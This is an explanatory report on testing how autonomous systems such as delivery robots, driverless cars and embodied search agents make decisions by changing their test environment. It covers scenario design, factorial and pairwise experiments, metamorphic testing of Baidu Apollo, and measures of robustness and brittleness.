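# Changing the test environment to examine how an autonomous system decides

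## What is being tested, and why the outcome alone is not enough

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues a goal without continuous human control. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars, underwater survey vehicles and software agents that carry out tasks through other programs. One way to learn how such a system decides is to change its surroundings and compare its behaviour before and after. A tester might move an obstacle, dim the light or alter a software tool's reply. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls this practice "experimentation and manipulation".

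Testers call the robot, vehicle or agent the system under test. An environmental factor is any feature of the surroundings that testers can set, and a scenario is a test situation in which every factor has a value.

Suppose a delivery robot stops when a shadow falls across its path. The camera may be faulty, or the software that interprets the image may have labelled the shadow a solid object. The software may also have labelled the shadow correctly, but a later step stopped the robot because its designers made it cautious on dark ground. Or the robot may have stopped for the person casting the shadow, rather than for the shadow itself. An observer would see the same behaviour in all four cases, but the first three need different repairs and the last needs none.

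Dusty Robotics, which makes floor-printing robots, explains in its support page *Robot Stops Unexpectedly on Reflective Glossy or Wet Floors* that the sensors can misread a reflection as an obstacle and trigger a safety stop when nothing is in the way. The company calls this expected behaviour. *Driving Through Ghosts*, by Buhler, Gaidon and colleagues, points out that safe systems typically keep missed detections low by accepting more false alarms, so they sometimes avoid imaginary obstacles. An unnecessary stop can therefore be a fault or the result of a trade-off that the designers knowingly accepted.

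### The decision cycle and the world model

The Department of Defense describes an autonomous system's decisions as a loop with four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA for short).

The robot observes by turning light, sound or radar echoes into digital data and cleaning up the signal. Its camera produces a grid of brightness values with a dark band across the middle. The robot orients by interpreting that data using stored information, such as a map and the current mission's settings. It may interpret the dark band as "object, two metres ahead, not moving" or as "flat ground in shade". It decides by working out possible sequences of moves and selecting one, which includes settling conflicts between goals such as arriving on time and avoiding collisions. It then acts by braking, which changes what the camera picks up next, and the loop starts again from a slightly different position.

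An autonomous system observes and acts in the physical world, but it orients and decides entirely in software, so those two steps can be tested in a simulated world.

*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) uses the words perceive, reason and select for the steps an autonomous system takes before it acts. The paper comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Sparrow and colleagues avoid calling the last step "decide" because a machine has already made decisions by then. While perceiving, it must decide whether a signal indicates an object, what kind of object, and how many there are. A person who looks at a dog simply sees a dog, but engineers have to design every stage between a robot's photon counts and the label. In driving software, turning sensor readings into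 a description of the surroundings is usually called perception, and working out courses of action and selecting one is called planning. The internal decision process is everything between input and action. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that some AI methods don't divide this process into clearly separate steps.

The system stores the output of perception in its world model, the information about itself and its surroundings that it uses to make decisions. Sparrow and colleagues describe the world model as a database. Its designers decide in advance what kinds of entry it can hold, and those choices carry assumptions that nobody can change while the system is running. If the delivery robot's database has entries for solid objects and free ground but none for shadows, the robot has to record every shadow as one or the other, however good its camera is.

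A tester who can read the world model can compare it with ground truth, the actual state of the test environment. The entries will usually look nothing like a human's picture of the scene, so somebody has to translate them first. What counts as an adequate entry also depends on the mission.

(The term has a second meaning. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, gives the name "World Model" to a generative simulator that produces artificial camera and lidar images, lidar being a laser-based distance sensor. That kind of world model is part of the test environment.)

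### Separate modules or one network

How much of a system's decision process a tester can read depends on how engineers built the system. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, divide driving systems into two types. In a module-based system, perception combines the camera and lidar data, localisation works out where the vehicle is, planning draws a short path towards the next sub-destination, and control converts the path into steering and speed instructions. Engineers can inspect the data each module passes to the next. An end-to-end system consists entirely of machine-learning models; in the pure case, one neural network converts raw pixels into steering commands. Such a network may never produce a readable description of the road. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes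 the difficulty of tracing errors to this lack of intermediate outputs.

Modules also create a problem, because one module's errors pass to the next. In an example from *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), the perception module misclassifies a traffic light, the planning module then chooses a wrong path, and the car may crash even though the planning software handled the information it had correctly. The problem is worse because the modules run in a loop. Shaw and colleagues note that one scenario often runs each module hundreds or thousands of times, and every output influences later sensor readings. So the original mistake may have happened hundreds of cycles before the crash.

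The industry has not agreed on a design. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building end-to-end systems. Waymo objects in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it is hard to understand how such systems reach decisions, and its vice president of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar. Waymo has a long head start to protect, as Axios observes, and its experience does not settle which design is better.

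Waymo's own design, described in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), falls in between. Its components exchange learned numerical codes and are trained together, but they also output readable descriptions of objects and road layout, and a separate layer checks each path before the car follows it. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a range of such intermediate designs. If a tester dims the light and the steering changes, any of these designs lets the tester check whether the list of objects changed too, while a pure end-to-end network provides much less evidence of why the steering changed.

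### Cognitive instrumentation

The Department of Defense uses the term "cognitive instrumentation" for recording and analysing a system's perception, reasoning and planning in order to learn why it acts as it does. The guidebook's account has four parts.

Embedded instrumentation means tools inside the system that capture data in real time, during tests and in operation. The aim is to distinguish between coding errors, inadequate algorithms, too little training data, and sensor or hardware problems. Data acquisition collects sensor readings, the system's internal representation of its environment, and the pathway by which it reached a decision. Visualisation and analysis turn those logs into something a person can use, such as a picture of the internal state that highlights where the system is uncertain. In experimentation and manipulation, the subject of this report, testers design specific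 scenarios and change environmental factors to observe how the system responds. This helps them evaluate how robust and adaptable its processes are.

Recordings, however detailed, capture only the situations that happened to occur, and in ordinary situations many features occur together. Changing the environment lets a tester separate them. In the Department's example of an opaque component, a vision module trained to recognise stop signs might in fact trigger a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, regardless of shape. A month of logs from ordinary streets could fail to expose this, because the relevant red objects there are nearly always stop signs. A tester can find out in an afternoon by holding up a red umbrella or a stop sign painted blue. Similarly, the delivery robot's log shows only that the shadow and the stop coincided. Casting the shadow again from a board on a pole,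 with nobody nearby, shows whether the stop depends on the shadow.

However, testers can manipulate a situation only if they can recreate it. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in autonomous heavy vehicles, contrasts its own method with tools such as ROCAS, which narrow down a cause by re-running a scenario many times while changing software and physical parameters. Those tools require a scenario that a simulator can replay. The paper's method uses only the recording of an incident, which may be all that is available after a failure at a remote site.

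The Department acknowledges that instrumentation complicates testing and requires specialised tools and expertise. Building the internal framework is expensive, and the volume of data may overwhelm the people who have to read it. Even with instrumentation, a system with AI components may not be understandable, in which case testers need separate methods for explaining AI outputs. In September 2025 the Department was recommending instrumentation but could not name any ready-made tools for it. The guidebook states that "resources are lacking" and refers readers to a 2019 survey of explainable AI.

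### The 2018 argument for looking inside

Sparrow and colleagues gave the fullest argument for changing the test environment to examine how a system decides, rather than just running it many times and counting the failures. Their argument has three premises.

*There are too many states to test.* A system's behaviour depends on the combination of its current inputs, the contents of its memory, the mission and the courses of action open to it. The Department of Defense puts the possible conditions and scenarios alone at billions to trillions. Twelve environmental factors with ten settings each give 10¹² scenarios, which would take about 32,000 years to simulate at one run per second, or 32 years with a thousand simulators in parallel. Standard statistical designs test a well-chosen subset and estimate the results for the rest, but this works only if the response varies in an orderly way between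 the tested points. Sparrow and colleagues expect highly nonlinear responses, where a small change in input can produce a very different action.

*Nobody knows the right distribution to sample from.* Opinion polls cope with large populations by sampling at random, and testers might hope to do likewise. The quantity they would want is the probability of failure, which Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write in essence as

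$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a course of events in the environment, $p$ is how likely each course is, $f(x)$ is what happens when the system meets it, and $\psi$ is the safety requirement. The term in brackets equals 1 when the system breaks the requirement and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of failures, weighted by how often each situation comes up. This share depends heavily on $p$. Suppose the delivery robot stops needlessly in 10% of runs with a shadow and never without one. If 5% of its routes have shadows, it fails on 0.5% of all routes, but on a street of tall buildings where 60% of routes have shadows, the same robot fails on 6%.

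Sparrow and colleagues hold that for autonomous systems the relevant distributions are likely to be unknown, even without an enemy trying to produce the awkward cases. This premise is stronger for some systems than for others. A robotaxi company with 200 million driverless miles has plenty of data to estimate $p$ for the cities it serves, though much less for rare events. There is almost no such data for a military vehicle sent somewhere it has never been tested.

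*A bad outcome does not reveal which step failed.* The paper's example is a radar system that should alert a human operator to threats, and an operator who keeps missing one type. Perhaps the radar does not detect it. Perhaps perception misclassifies it, or the system reasons that no alert is appropriate, or it selects a poor way of giving the alert, or the alert appears and the operator overlooks it. Counting missed threats more precisely does nothing to choose between these. (The authors go on to separate several kinds of internal failure, each with its own test.)

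They conclude from the three premises that mission-level results and black-box tests, which use only inputs and outward behaviour, cannot establish that such a system is dependable, so testers need to examine its internal workings. They exempt simple systems, such as anti-lock brakes that act when one easily understood reading crosses a threshold, because these have few enough possible states for ordinary testing.

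The third premise is enough on its own to show that engineers need internal data to repair the system. The other two show that outcome counts cannot certify it. Internal recordings do not solve that problem, because they also come only from the runs that testers make and do not reduce the number of possible states. However, they let testers learn more from each run. If the log shows that the robot recorded the shadow as a solid object, the tester can predict trouble with fresh tarmac and oil stains without having tried either. Sparrow and colleagues therefore propose an assurance argument, a structured case built from all the available evidence, rather than promising proof. They compare it with how the military already approves explosive materials whose accident rates of one in a million are too low to measure by testing.

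### What black-box tests find without access

Testers have, however, found many faults without examining a system's internals. Corso and colleagues call black-box validation "often the only feasible option for large complex systems". It needs no specification of the internals, and it works on neural networks far too large to verify by mathematical proof.

A recent example is strong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, tested Baidu Apollo, an industry-grade driving system, in simulation. They had no direct control over Apollo and could set only how the surrounding vehicles drove, second by second. Their program first searched for scenarios with many conflicts, meaning moments when two vehicles reach the same spot within a short time of each other. It then altered those scenarios until the conflicts became collisions. On a straight road this produced up to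 12 distinct types of collision in one run, against 6 and 10 for two earlier search programs, and on unrestricted roads 14 types against 11 for a third. (The abstract speaks of "doubling" the variety found by earlier methods, which holds only against the weakest of them.)

Black-box tests are insufficient on their own, but they are very good at showing that a fault exists. They are much worse at showing that none remains, since Corso and colleagues concede that complete coverage could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples. Knowing the type of collision also doesn't identify its cause. Chen and colleagues save each collision caused by the system under test for replay and detailed analysis, where the search for a cause can begin. Shaw and colleagues found that researchers have given far less attention to locating and repairing faults than to finding failures. Even knowing which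 module is at fault may not help an engineer much. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) cites studies of Apollo and of Autoware, another driving system, in which planning was the main source of failures, with more than five hundred bug-fix patterns.

Black-box testing and manipulation also overlap. The red umbrella test, for example, requires no access to the vision module. Testers can use carefully chosen changes to learn what a decision depends on without looking inside the system, and they can use searches to find the conditions at which the decision flips. Internal records then help explain the dependence.

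### Simulation, closed track and field

Testers can change an environment in three kinds of place, and they pay differently in each.

In simulation, each run costs little, nobody gets hurt, and the tester can repeat a scenario with exactly one factor changed. Most of the money is spent at the start, on models, computing infrastructure and specialist staff. The Department of Defense also notes that government testers may have to negotiate contracts to get the decision software, and that some of this software works properly only in real time, which removes the advantage of fast simulation. The simulated world may also leave out something that matters. If the simulator renders shadows badly, even a thousand runs will reveal little about how the delivery robot responds to real shadows.

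Replaying a recorded drive takes even fewer resources, but Waymo found it insufficient because the recorded traffic does not react to the car. If a tester adds a shadow to the recording and the car brakes, the vehicles behind it keep moving as they did in the original drive. Waymo relies on closed-loop simulation, in which other road users respond to what the car does.

A closed track brings back real sensors and real physics, and the tester still controls most factors. However, each run needs staff and equipment and happens in real time. If the real machine is too valuable to risk, testers can run its software on a stand-in, though the results may not carry over to the real machine. For aircraft, the Department describes a progression from simulated physics to small drones, then to the X-62A VISTA, a modified fighter jet, and only then to the intended aircraft. Testers can also mix settings,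 so that a real vehicle on a track responds to simulated traffic, but connecting the two is difficult.

Field testing exposes the system to the real distribution of events but gives the tester little control. Rare situations occur unpredictably, and mistakes can injure bystanders. Waymo maintains that there is no substitute for driverless miles, because they reveal situations that simulations or human supervision might mask. That argument favours a company that already has those miles, but the Department similarly calls simulation a complement to live testing and warns against treating it as a replacement. The field is still the most awkward of the three settings for finding out *why* a system acted, because a tester on the pavement has to wait for the sunlight to change, while one on a track can block a lamp with a board.

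## Choosing what to change and what response to expect

To test how the delivery robot handles shadows, a tester has to decide which features of the street to vary, how far to vary them, and what the robot should do in each case. If the tester varies only the darkness of the shadow, they can't find out whether the robot reacts to the shadow's shape. A tester who expects the wrong response will count sensible behaviour as a fault.

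### From a situation to a scenario space

Testers usually start from a description in ordinary words, such as "the robot meets a pedestrian on a pavement at dusk". Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) call this a functional scenario in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, their review of 86 papers on driving tests. The tester turns it into a logical scenario by naming the environmental factors and giving each a range. For example, the sun might be 0 to 15 degrees above the horizon and the pedestrian 2 to 20 metres away. Each set of specific values within those ranges is a concrete scenario, and together the concrete scenarios make up the scenario space.

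Zhang and colleagues assume that the logical scenario always covers less than the original words, because nobody can list every factor that matters. If the tester never thinks of wet leaves, for example, no run will include them. They say unknown dangerous scenarios come from either a factor that nobody listed or an unforeseen combination of listed factors. More runs in the same scenario space can uncover only the unforeseen combinations.

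A checklist makes it less likely that testers overlook a factor. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) sorts everything in a road scene into six layers. It extends to cities a scheme that German researchers first used for motorways.

| Layer | What it holds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, signs, traffic-light posts |
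| 2 | Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, street lamps |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks signs, a fallen tree |
| 4 | Dynamic objects | Pedestrians, animals, moving and parked cars |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Rain, fog, wind, sunlight, lamplight |
| 6 | Digital information | Traffic-light states, radio messages between vehicles |

One object can belong to different layers at different times. A tree belongs to layer 2 while it is standing, layer 4 while it is falling, and layer 3 once it lies across the road. Zhang and colleagues add a layer 0 for the state of the vehicle itself and its driver.

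The scheme describes the world as it is and leaves out what any machine perceives. Fog is in layer 5, but the scheme does not record that fog hides a cyclist from one particular car, although a tester can work that out from the positions. This is the right choice for these tests, because a factor such as "pedestrian is hard to see" would assume what the tester is trying to find out. The layers also help to keep a test small. Scholtes and colleagues point out that testers can try out planning software with only roads, signs and dynamic objects, whereas perception also has to cope with roadside clutter and weather.

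Ranges alone produce a lot of nonsense. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, observe that placing twelve cars on a road at random gives cars that face sideways and cars that overlap. They designed Scenic, a programming language in which a short program stands for a whole family of scenes. A program for a badly parked car could look like this:

```
ego = Car
gap = Range(0.3, 1.0)
tilt = Uniform(-1, 1) * Range(5, 25) deg
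kerbSpot = OrientedPoint on visible curb
parked = Car left of kerbSpot by gap,
    facing tilt relative to roadDirection
require (distance from ego to parked) < 30
```

The first line creates the car whose camera supplies the view. The next two lines define environmental factors, the gap to the kerb in metres and an angle of 5 to 25 degrees in either direction. The program then picks a random visible point on the kerb and puts a second car beside it at that gap and angle. The last line adds the constraint that the two cars be no more than 30 metres apart. By default, Scenic also requires objects to stay inside the mapped area, not overlap and be visible from the first car. The software draws scenes at random and discards any that break a constraint. For the reasonable scenarios that Fremont and colleagues tried, finding a valid scene took at most several hundred draws and a few seconds.

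Constraints can also exclude realistic scenes. Scenic's cars face along the road unless the tester specifies otherwise, which avoids absurd scenes but leaves out a car that has spun round on ice.

### Changing the world or changing the signal

A tester can change the environment, for instance by switching off a street lamp, or edit the data after the sensor records it. *LiRTest*, a tool from 2022, edits lidar recordings to imitate weather.

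Editing takes little effort and yields two inputs that are identical except for the edit. It also suits a test of the perception software alone. But a real change in the world has many effects at once. Rain blurs the view, makes the road shine, lengthens braking distances and makes pedestrians run. Tian (2017) lists a Hyundai that crashed during testing for a 2014 competition. According to the comment quoted there, the sensors missed signs, lane markings and even pedestrians because of the car's shifting angle in the rain and the direction of the sun. Painting raindrops onto a picture from a dry day would not reproduce the angle or the direction of the sun. An edit can also produce a signal that no real sensor would deliver, which makes it unclear whether a failure matters.

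Changing the test environment can alter more than the intended factor. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering in Maryland tested simulated drones by rotating the whole landscape. They reasonably assumed that a drone should fly the same way whichever direction is north. In some orientations, the drone had trouble landing. The researchers had rotated every object except the sun, so a shadow fell across the landing pad. The test revealed a real weakness in the drone's vision, but one unrelated to rotation.

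### One factor at a time or several together

The simplest plan is to choose a baseline scenario and change one factor at a time, holding the rest fixed. If the runs are repeatable and the decision changes, that factor caused the change. With ten factors at five levels each, this takes one baseline run and four more for each factor, or 41 runs.

When testers change two factors together, they can't easily separate the effects. Fremont and colleagues tested a neural network that detects cars in images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Its precision, the share of its detections that matched a real car, was 85.7% in sunny scenes at noon and 72.8% in rainy scenes at midnight. Testers can't tell from these two sets how much of the drop came from rain and how much from darkness. They would also need to test the network on rainy scenes at noon and clear scenes at midnight.

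A factorial design tests every combination of levels. It separates the effects of the factors, as the rain example requires, and shows whether one factor's effect depends on another factor. Statisticians call that dependence an interaction, and changing one factor at a time can miss it.

Suppose the delivery robot meets a pedestrian 1,000 times in each of four conditions, and the tester counts how often the robot fails to detect the person. The numbers are invented.

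| | Light clothing | Dark clothing |
|---|---|---|
| No glare | 10 misses | 30 misses |
| Glare | 20 misses | 400 misses |

A tester who starts from light clothing without glare and changes one factor at a time sees the miss rate rise from 1% to 2% with glare, and from 1% to 3% with dark clothing. Both look harmless. If the two effects simply added up, glare and dark clothing together would give 4%. The actual rate is 40%, so the interaction accounts for the other 36 percentage points, and the fourth condition produces 400 of the 460 misses. (One can imagine why: the robot might find people by their brightness or by their outline, and only the combination takes away both.)

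The combination can dominate in the field even if it is rare. Say that 20% of encounters involve glare and 30% involve dark clothing, independently of each other. Then only 6% involve both. The overall miss rate is

$$0.56 \times 1\% + 0.14 \times 2\% + 0.24 \times 3\% + 0.06 \times 40\% = 3.96\%$$

and the last term contributes 2.4 points of it, about 61% of all misses.

Averages can also hide how one factor's effect depends on another. Glare adds 1 point to the miss rate for pedestrians in light clothing and 37 points for those in dark clothing, which averages to 19. An engineer who saw only the average effect of each factor would look for the wrong problem.

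Fremont and colleagues ran into a case of this when their network mistook one car, seen from behind, for three. To find out why, they generated sets of 150 images, varying a few features in each set and keeping most of the scene fixed. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision to 80.3%, while changing only the background raised it to 50.5%, so model and colour seemed to be the main causes. But in later sets with the car close to the camera, precision was 53.1% when position varied and 58.6% when the model varied, and the researchers concluded that the model mattered little at close range. The set that scored 80.3% also varied colour, which may explain some of the difference between that score and 58.6%. Still, they would have reached the wrong conclusion if they had stopped after the first round.

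### How many runs the combinations take

Full factorial designs soon become too large. Even ten factors at only five levels give $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ scenarios.

A common compromise is to cover every pair of levels from different factors at least once, instead of every full combination. For example, three factors with two levels each (glare or none, dark or light clothing, wet or dry ground) have eight full combinations, but four scenarios are enough to cover every pair.

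| Run | Glare | Clothing | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Light | Dry |
| 2 | No | Dark | Wet |
| 3 | Yes | Light | Wet |
| 4 | Yes | Dark | Dry |

Any two columns contain all four combinations. The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with five levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has $5 \times 5 = 25$ combinations of levels, so there are 1,125 level pairs to cover. Each run covers 45 of them, one for every pair of factors, so at least $1{,}125 / 45 = 25$ runs are necessary. Ten factors need more than 25 runs, because a table that covers each level pair exactly once exists only for up to six factors at five levels, but a few dozen are enough.

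That is far fewer than 9.8 million, but it leaves many combinations of three factors untested. The four-run table never puts glare, dark clothing and wet ground together, so it can't reveal a failure that needs all three. Ten factors form 120 groups of three, each with 125 combinations of levels, for a total of 15,000 triples. A 40-run design covers at most $40 \times 120 = 4{,}800$ of them, or 32%.

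There is also a problem with failures that happen only some of the time. In the invented example, the robot misses a pedestrian in dark clothing and glare 40% of the time. If the design includes that pair once, there is a 60% chance that the run goes well and the tester notices nothing. And if the run does fail, it contains 45 level pairs, any of which could be responsible. So a pairwise design is good for a first sweep. After a failure, the tester still has to go back and change the factors one by one, or run a small factorial design on the suspects. (Other methods use the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones.)

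### Judging a response when nobody knows the best one

The tester also needs an expected response, a rule for how the decision should change, or stay the same, when a given factor changes. A fixed safety limit is sometimes enough. Fremont and colleagues tested a simulated driving agent as it turned right at a junction while another car ran a red light, and required the two cars to stay more than 5 metres apart. The agent broke this limit in about 21% of 2,000 runs on one map and about 17% of 2,000 runs on another. A limit like this is easy to check, but it covers very little of what makes a decision good, since a car that never pulled out would also do very well on the test.

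Most decisions have no agreed right answer. Nobody can name the one correct steering angle for a given photograph, or the best route through a house that the robot has never seen. A tester can check such decisions without knowing the right answer by using a metamorphic relation, which is a rule about how the outputs for two related scenarios should compare. For example, adding a shadow on flat ground should not change the robot's path, and moving a pedestrian closer should not make it speed up. If the relation is correct and a pair of runs breaks it, at least one of the two decisions was wrong, though the relation doesn't identify which.

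The method can't detect consistent mistakes. A robot that overlooks the same pedestrian with and without the shadow satisfies the relation perfectly.

Liu, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, cite as an early success Zhou and Sun's 2019 test of Baidu Apollo. Zhou and Sun looked at the part of Apollo that finds obstacles in lidar data, where each laser reflection is a point in space. Apollo first uses a map to discard points that lie outside the roads and junctions where the car could drive, and a neural network then looks for obstacles among the rest. Extra points outside the driving area should therefore make no difference to the obstacles inside it. As an extreme example, an insect 100 metres away from the road should not make a pedestrian vanish. If $O$ is the set of obstacles that Apollo finds in the original data and $O'$ the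 set it finds after the addition, the relation is

$$O \subseteq O'$$

They took 1,000 frames of Baidu's own recordings, added random points outside the driving area, and ran the software on the original and altered frames. They did this with 10, 100 and 1,000 added points, selecting new frames each time. A frame normally held more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was around 1% of the data.

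| Points added | Frame pairs | Pairs with fewer obstacles after the addition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 27 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 1,000 | 121 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) |

In one case, adding ten points was enough to make the system miss a pedestrian. Zhou and Sun reported the fault in March 2018, and Baidu's team confirmed it nine days later.

These counts are probably too low, because Zhou and Sun compared only the number of obstacles for simplicity. A frame in which Apollo lost a real car and gained an imaginary one would have passed. The counts also don't show how often a car would hit a pedestrian, even though obstacles went missing in a third of frames. The test covered single frames and left out the later stage that tracks obstacles from one frame to the next. Zhang and colleagues point out that if sudden glare makes a camera system miss the car ahead for one frame, tracking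 will very likely repair the gap. The test does show that the software violated its own specification, and it did so without anyone labelling obstacles by hand. In *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) found a related problem in Baidu's later camera software, which detected obstacles inconsistently when the brightness changed in particular regions of a scene.

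Steering angles, unlike obstacle counts, vary continuously, so the tester has to decide how much change is too much. Liu and colleagues applied 75 metamorphic relations to three neural networks that steer a car from camera images, using 5,615 pictures of real roads. For one of these networks, Chauffeur, the average violation rate fell from 37.8% at the strictest tolerance to 22.0% at the tolerance they chose, 7.3% at a looser one and 0.4% at the loosest. A violation rate is therefore hard to interpret without its tolerance. Ideally, the tester should derive the tolerance from a physical limit, such as the steering error that would carry the car out of its lane.

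Comparisons between networks and between kinds of change are still informative when the tolerance is fixed. Liu and colleagues found that relations combining an added vehicle with a change of weather, road surface or light generally exposed more failures than relations with only one or the other. The failure rate for combined relations reached 30.2% for Chauffeur and 28.1% for a second network, Rambo. The third, Autumn, stayed between 11.4% and 14.9% in every category. The higher rates for combined changes fit the concern about interactions but don't prove that one occurred, because two separate effects that simply add up would also produce them.

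### Checking that the task was still possible

If a tester moves a pallet in a warehouse and the robot no longer reaches the shelf, the robot may have planned badly or the pallet may have blocked the only route. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool for distinguishing these cases. Differential testing means giving two systems the same input and comparing the results. AIProbe compares the agent with a search program that has the same actions available but uses none of the agent's software. If the search finds a way to complete the task and the agent fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent. If no way exists, it attributes the failure to the environment.

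The tester supplies a template that lists each factor, its range and whether it may change. One factor's range can depend on another's. For instance, in a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping in lava, the number of lava squares can range from zero to the total number of squares. AIProbe picks values by Latin hypercube sampling. To draw 100 scenarios, it divides each factor's range into 100 equal slices and takes one value from each slice. This covers each factor's range evenly but doesn't guarantee that any particular pair of values occurs together.

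The lava results show how badly a raw failure count can mislead. On average, 6,815 of the 10,000 generated tasks had no solution, and the standard agent made no errors on the remaining 3,185 or so. A tester who didn't check whether tasks could be solved would have recorded a 68% failure rate for an agent that solved every solvable task. So many tasks were unsolvable because the number of lava squares could be anything up to the full grid, which made many grids mostly lava. All the generated scenarios satisfied the constraints, but most were useless for testing the agent. When Mehta and colleagues removed lava from the information the agent used for planning, it failed about 2,138 of the solvable tasks, so those tasks could still expose a bad agent.

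The check depends on how well the search works. In the game Flappy Bird, where a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes, the search ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 tasks, leaving their status unknown. In a walking-robot simulation, the same actions did not always lead to the same result, so the method could not separate the two kinds of error at all. A test with a real robot would have the same difficulty.

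Another limitation is that a successful search proves only that a solution existed, not that a sensible agent should have found it with the information it had. More computing time won't fix this. The search program can try a sequence of moves in the simulator, run into trouble, back up and try another, while a real agent gets one attempt and may not be able to see round the next corner. This hardly matters in the lava world, where the standard agent plans with an accurate model of the grid, but it matters a great deal for a robot exploring an unfamiliar building.

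### When the relation itself is wrong

The same issue comes up in a study of plan quality. In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that search simulated homes for an object, such as a bed or a basketball. They wanted to catch agents that reach the object by a wastefully long route. Nobody had worked out the best route for each task, so they used four metamorphic relations, all based on the idea that a change that makes the task harder, or that should be irrelevant, should never make the route shorter.

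- *Detour.* The agent heads for a different object for the first quarter of the original number of steps and then resumes its task.
- *Wrong action.* Halfway through the original route, the tester replaces one move with a very different one and lets the agent continue from there.
- *Stricter condition.* The agent has to manage with a narrower field of view, down to 75% of the original.
- *Irrelevant scenery.* The tester changes the materials of objects, or the colour and brightness of the light.

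In the first relation, for example, if $C$ is the number of steps, then going from $A$ to $C'$ by way of $B$ should cost at least as much as going directly:

$$C(A \to B) + C(B \to C') \geq C(A \to C')$$

The researchers ran 200 pairs of tasks for each relation on each of four planning models and left out pairs in which either run failed. Across the models, the changed task took fewer steps than the original in 33.6% of cases for the detour, 20.3% for the wrong action, 36.9% for the narrower view and 37.0% for the scenery. In one case, an agent took 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 when the researchers added a stop on the way.

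Wu and colleagues define a decision as non-optimal if any shorter sequence of actions would have completed the task. Their results hold under that definition, since the shorter run shows that a shorter route existed. But they also attribute the violations to flaws in the agents' decision-making, which two of their own examples make doubtful. In one, the agent on a detour saw more of the home early on, which helped it find the target. In the other, an agent found a bed in 44 steps under dim light, compared with 149 under bright light, because the bed stood out better from its background, so the light was relevant to the task after all. The agent's vision may well be at fault for missing the bed in bright light, but nothing in this example suggests that its planning was.

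The underlying problem is that the inequality holds for a planner that knows the map, whereas these agents were searching. If a pillow is equally likely to be in the left or the right bedroom, and the left one is slightly nearer, a sensible agent goes left first. When the pillow is on the right, any disturbance that sends the agent there first will shorten the route, and the test will record a violation even though the agent made the best choice available. Some violations would therefore occur even if every agent searched perfectly. If a change altered the agent's route at random, without tending to shorten or lengthen it, close to half of the changed runs would be shorter. The rates of 20% to 37% are hard to interpret without knowing how often the changed runs were longer, and by how much.

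A better version of the detour relation would compare averages over many homes and starting points. An agent that searches as well as its information allows can be unlucky in one home, but a forced detour should not shorten its search on average. If it does, the agent could have used a better way of searching than its usual one. This version needs many more runs to reach a conclusion, and the tester has to choose homes that resemble those the agent was built for.

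Relations that require the output not to change can fail in a simpler way, when the tester changes a factor too much. Liu and colleagues darkened their road images in steps and expected the steering to stay roughly the same. Chauffeur's violation rate was 2.3%, 3.1% and 4.2% at the first three steps and 45.2% at the last. The other two networks also had their highest rates at the last step, 45.1% and 58.7%, where the image was completely dark. Such an image contains no information about where the road goes, and a good driver would stop. The last step is therefore a poor test of how well these networks steer, yet it raises Chauffeur's average violation rate for darkness from 3.2% to 13.7%.

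## Robustness, adaptability and brittleness

A good driver steers as before when the light on a road fades a little, but stops when it fails completely. The same environmental factor can require the old decision over part of its range and a new one over the rest, and a system may handle only one of these cases well.

Suppose the system makes an acceptable decision, $d_0$, in a baseline scenario. The tester then changes one or more factors, and the system makes a decision $d$ in the changed scenario.

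- If $d_0$ would still be acceptable, the change should not matter. The system is **robust** to it if $d$ is acceptable.
- If $d_0$ would no longer be acceptable, the change does matter. The system **adapts** to it if $d$ is acceptable.

Robustness in this sense doesn't require the system to make the same decision every time. If a delivery robot passes a lamp post on the left instead of the right after a shadow falls, it has still chosen well.

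Two changes to a test environment can look almost the same when only one of them should affect a system's decisions. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, give an example from Monopoly, where players may build houses on a property only after buying every property of its colour. Boardwalk and Park Place are the only two blue ones. If both turn lime green, the game works as before and a program should keep playing the same way. If only Boardwalk turns lime green, it is the only property of its colour and its owner can build there at once, so a good player should want it more.

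**Brittleness** is a large loss of performance after a small change that a competent system would handle. Testers need a point of comparison to judge what a competent system would handle, such as a human driver, a rival system or a search program like AIProbe's. A robot that fails because a pallet blocks its only route isn't brittle, because a competent system would fail too.

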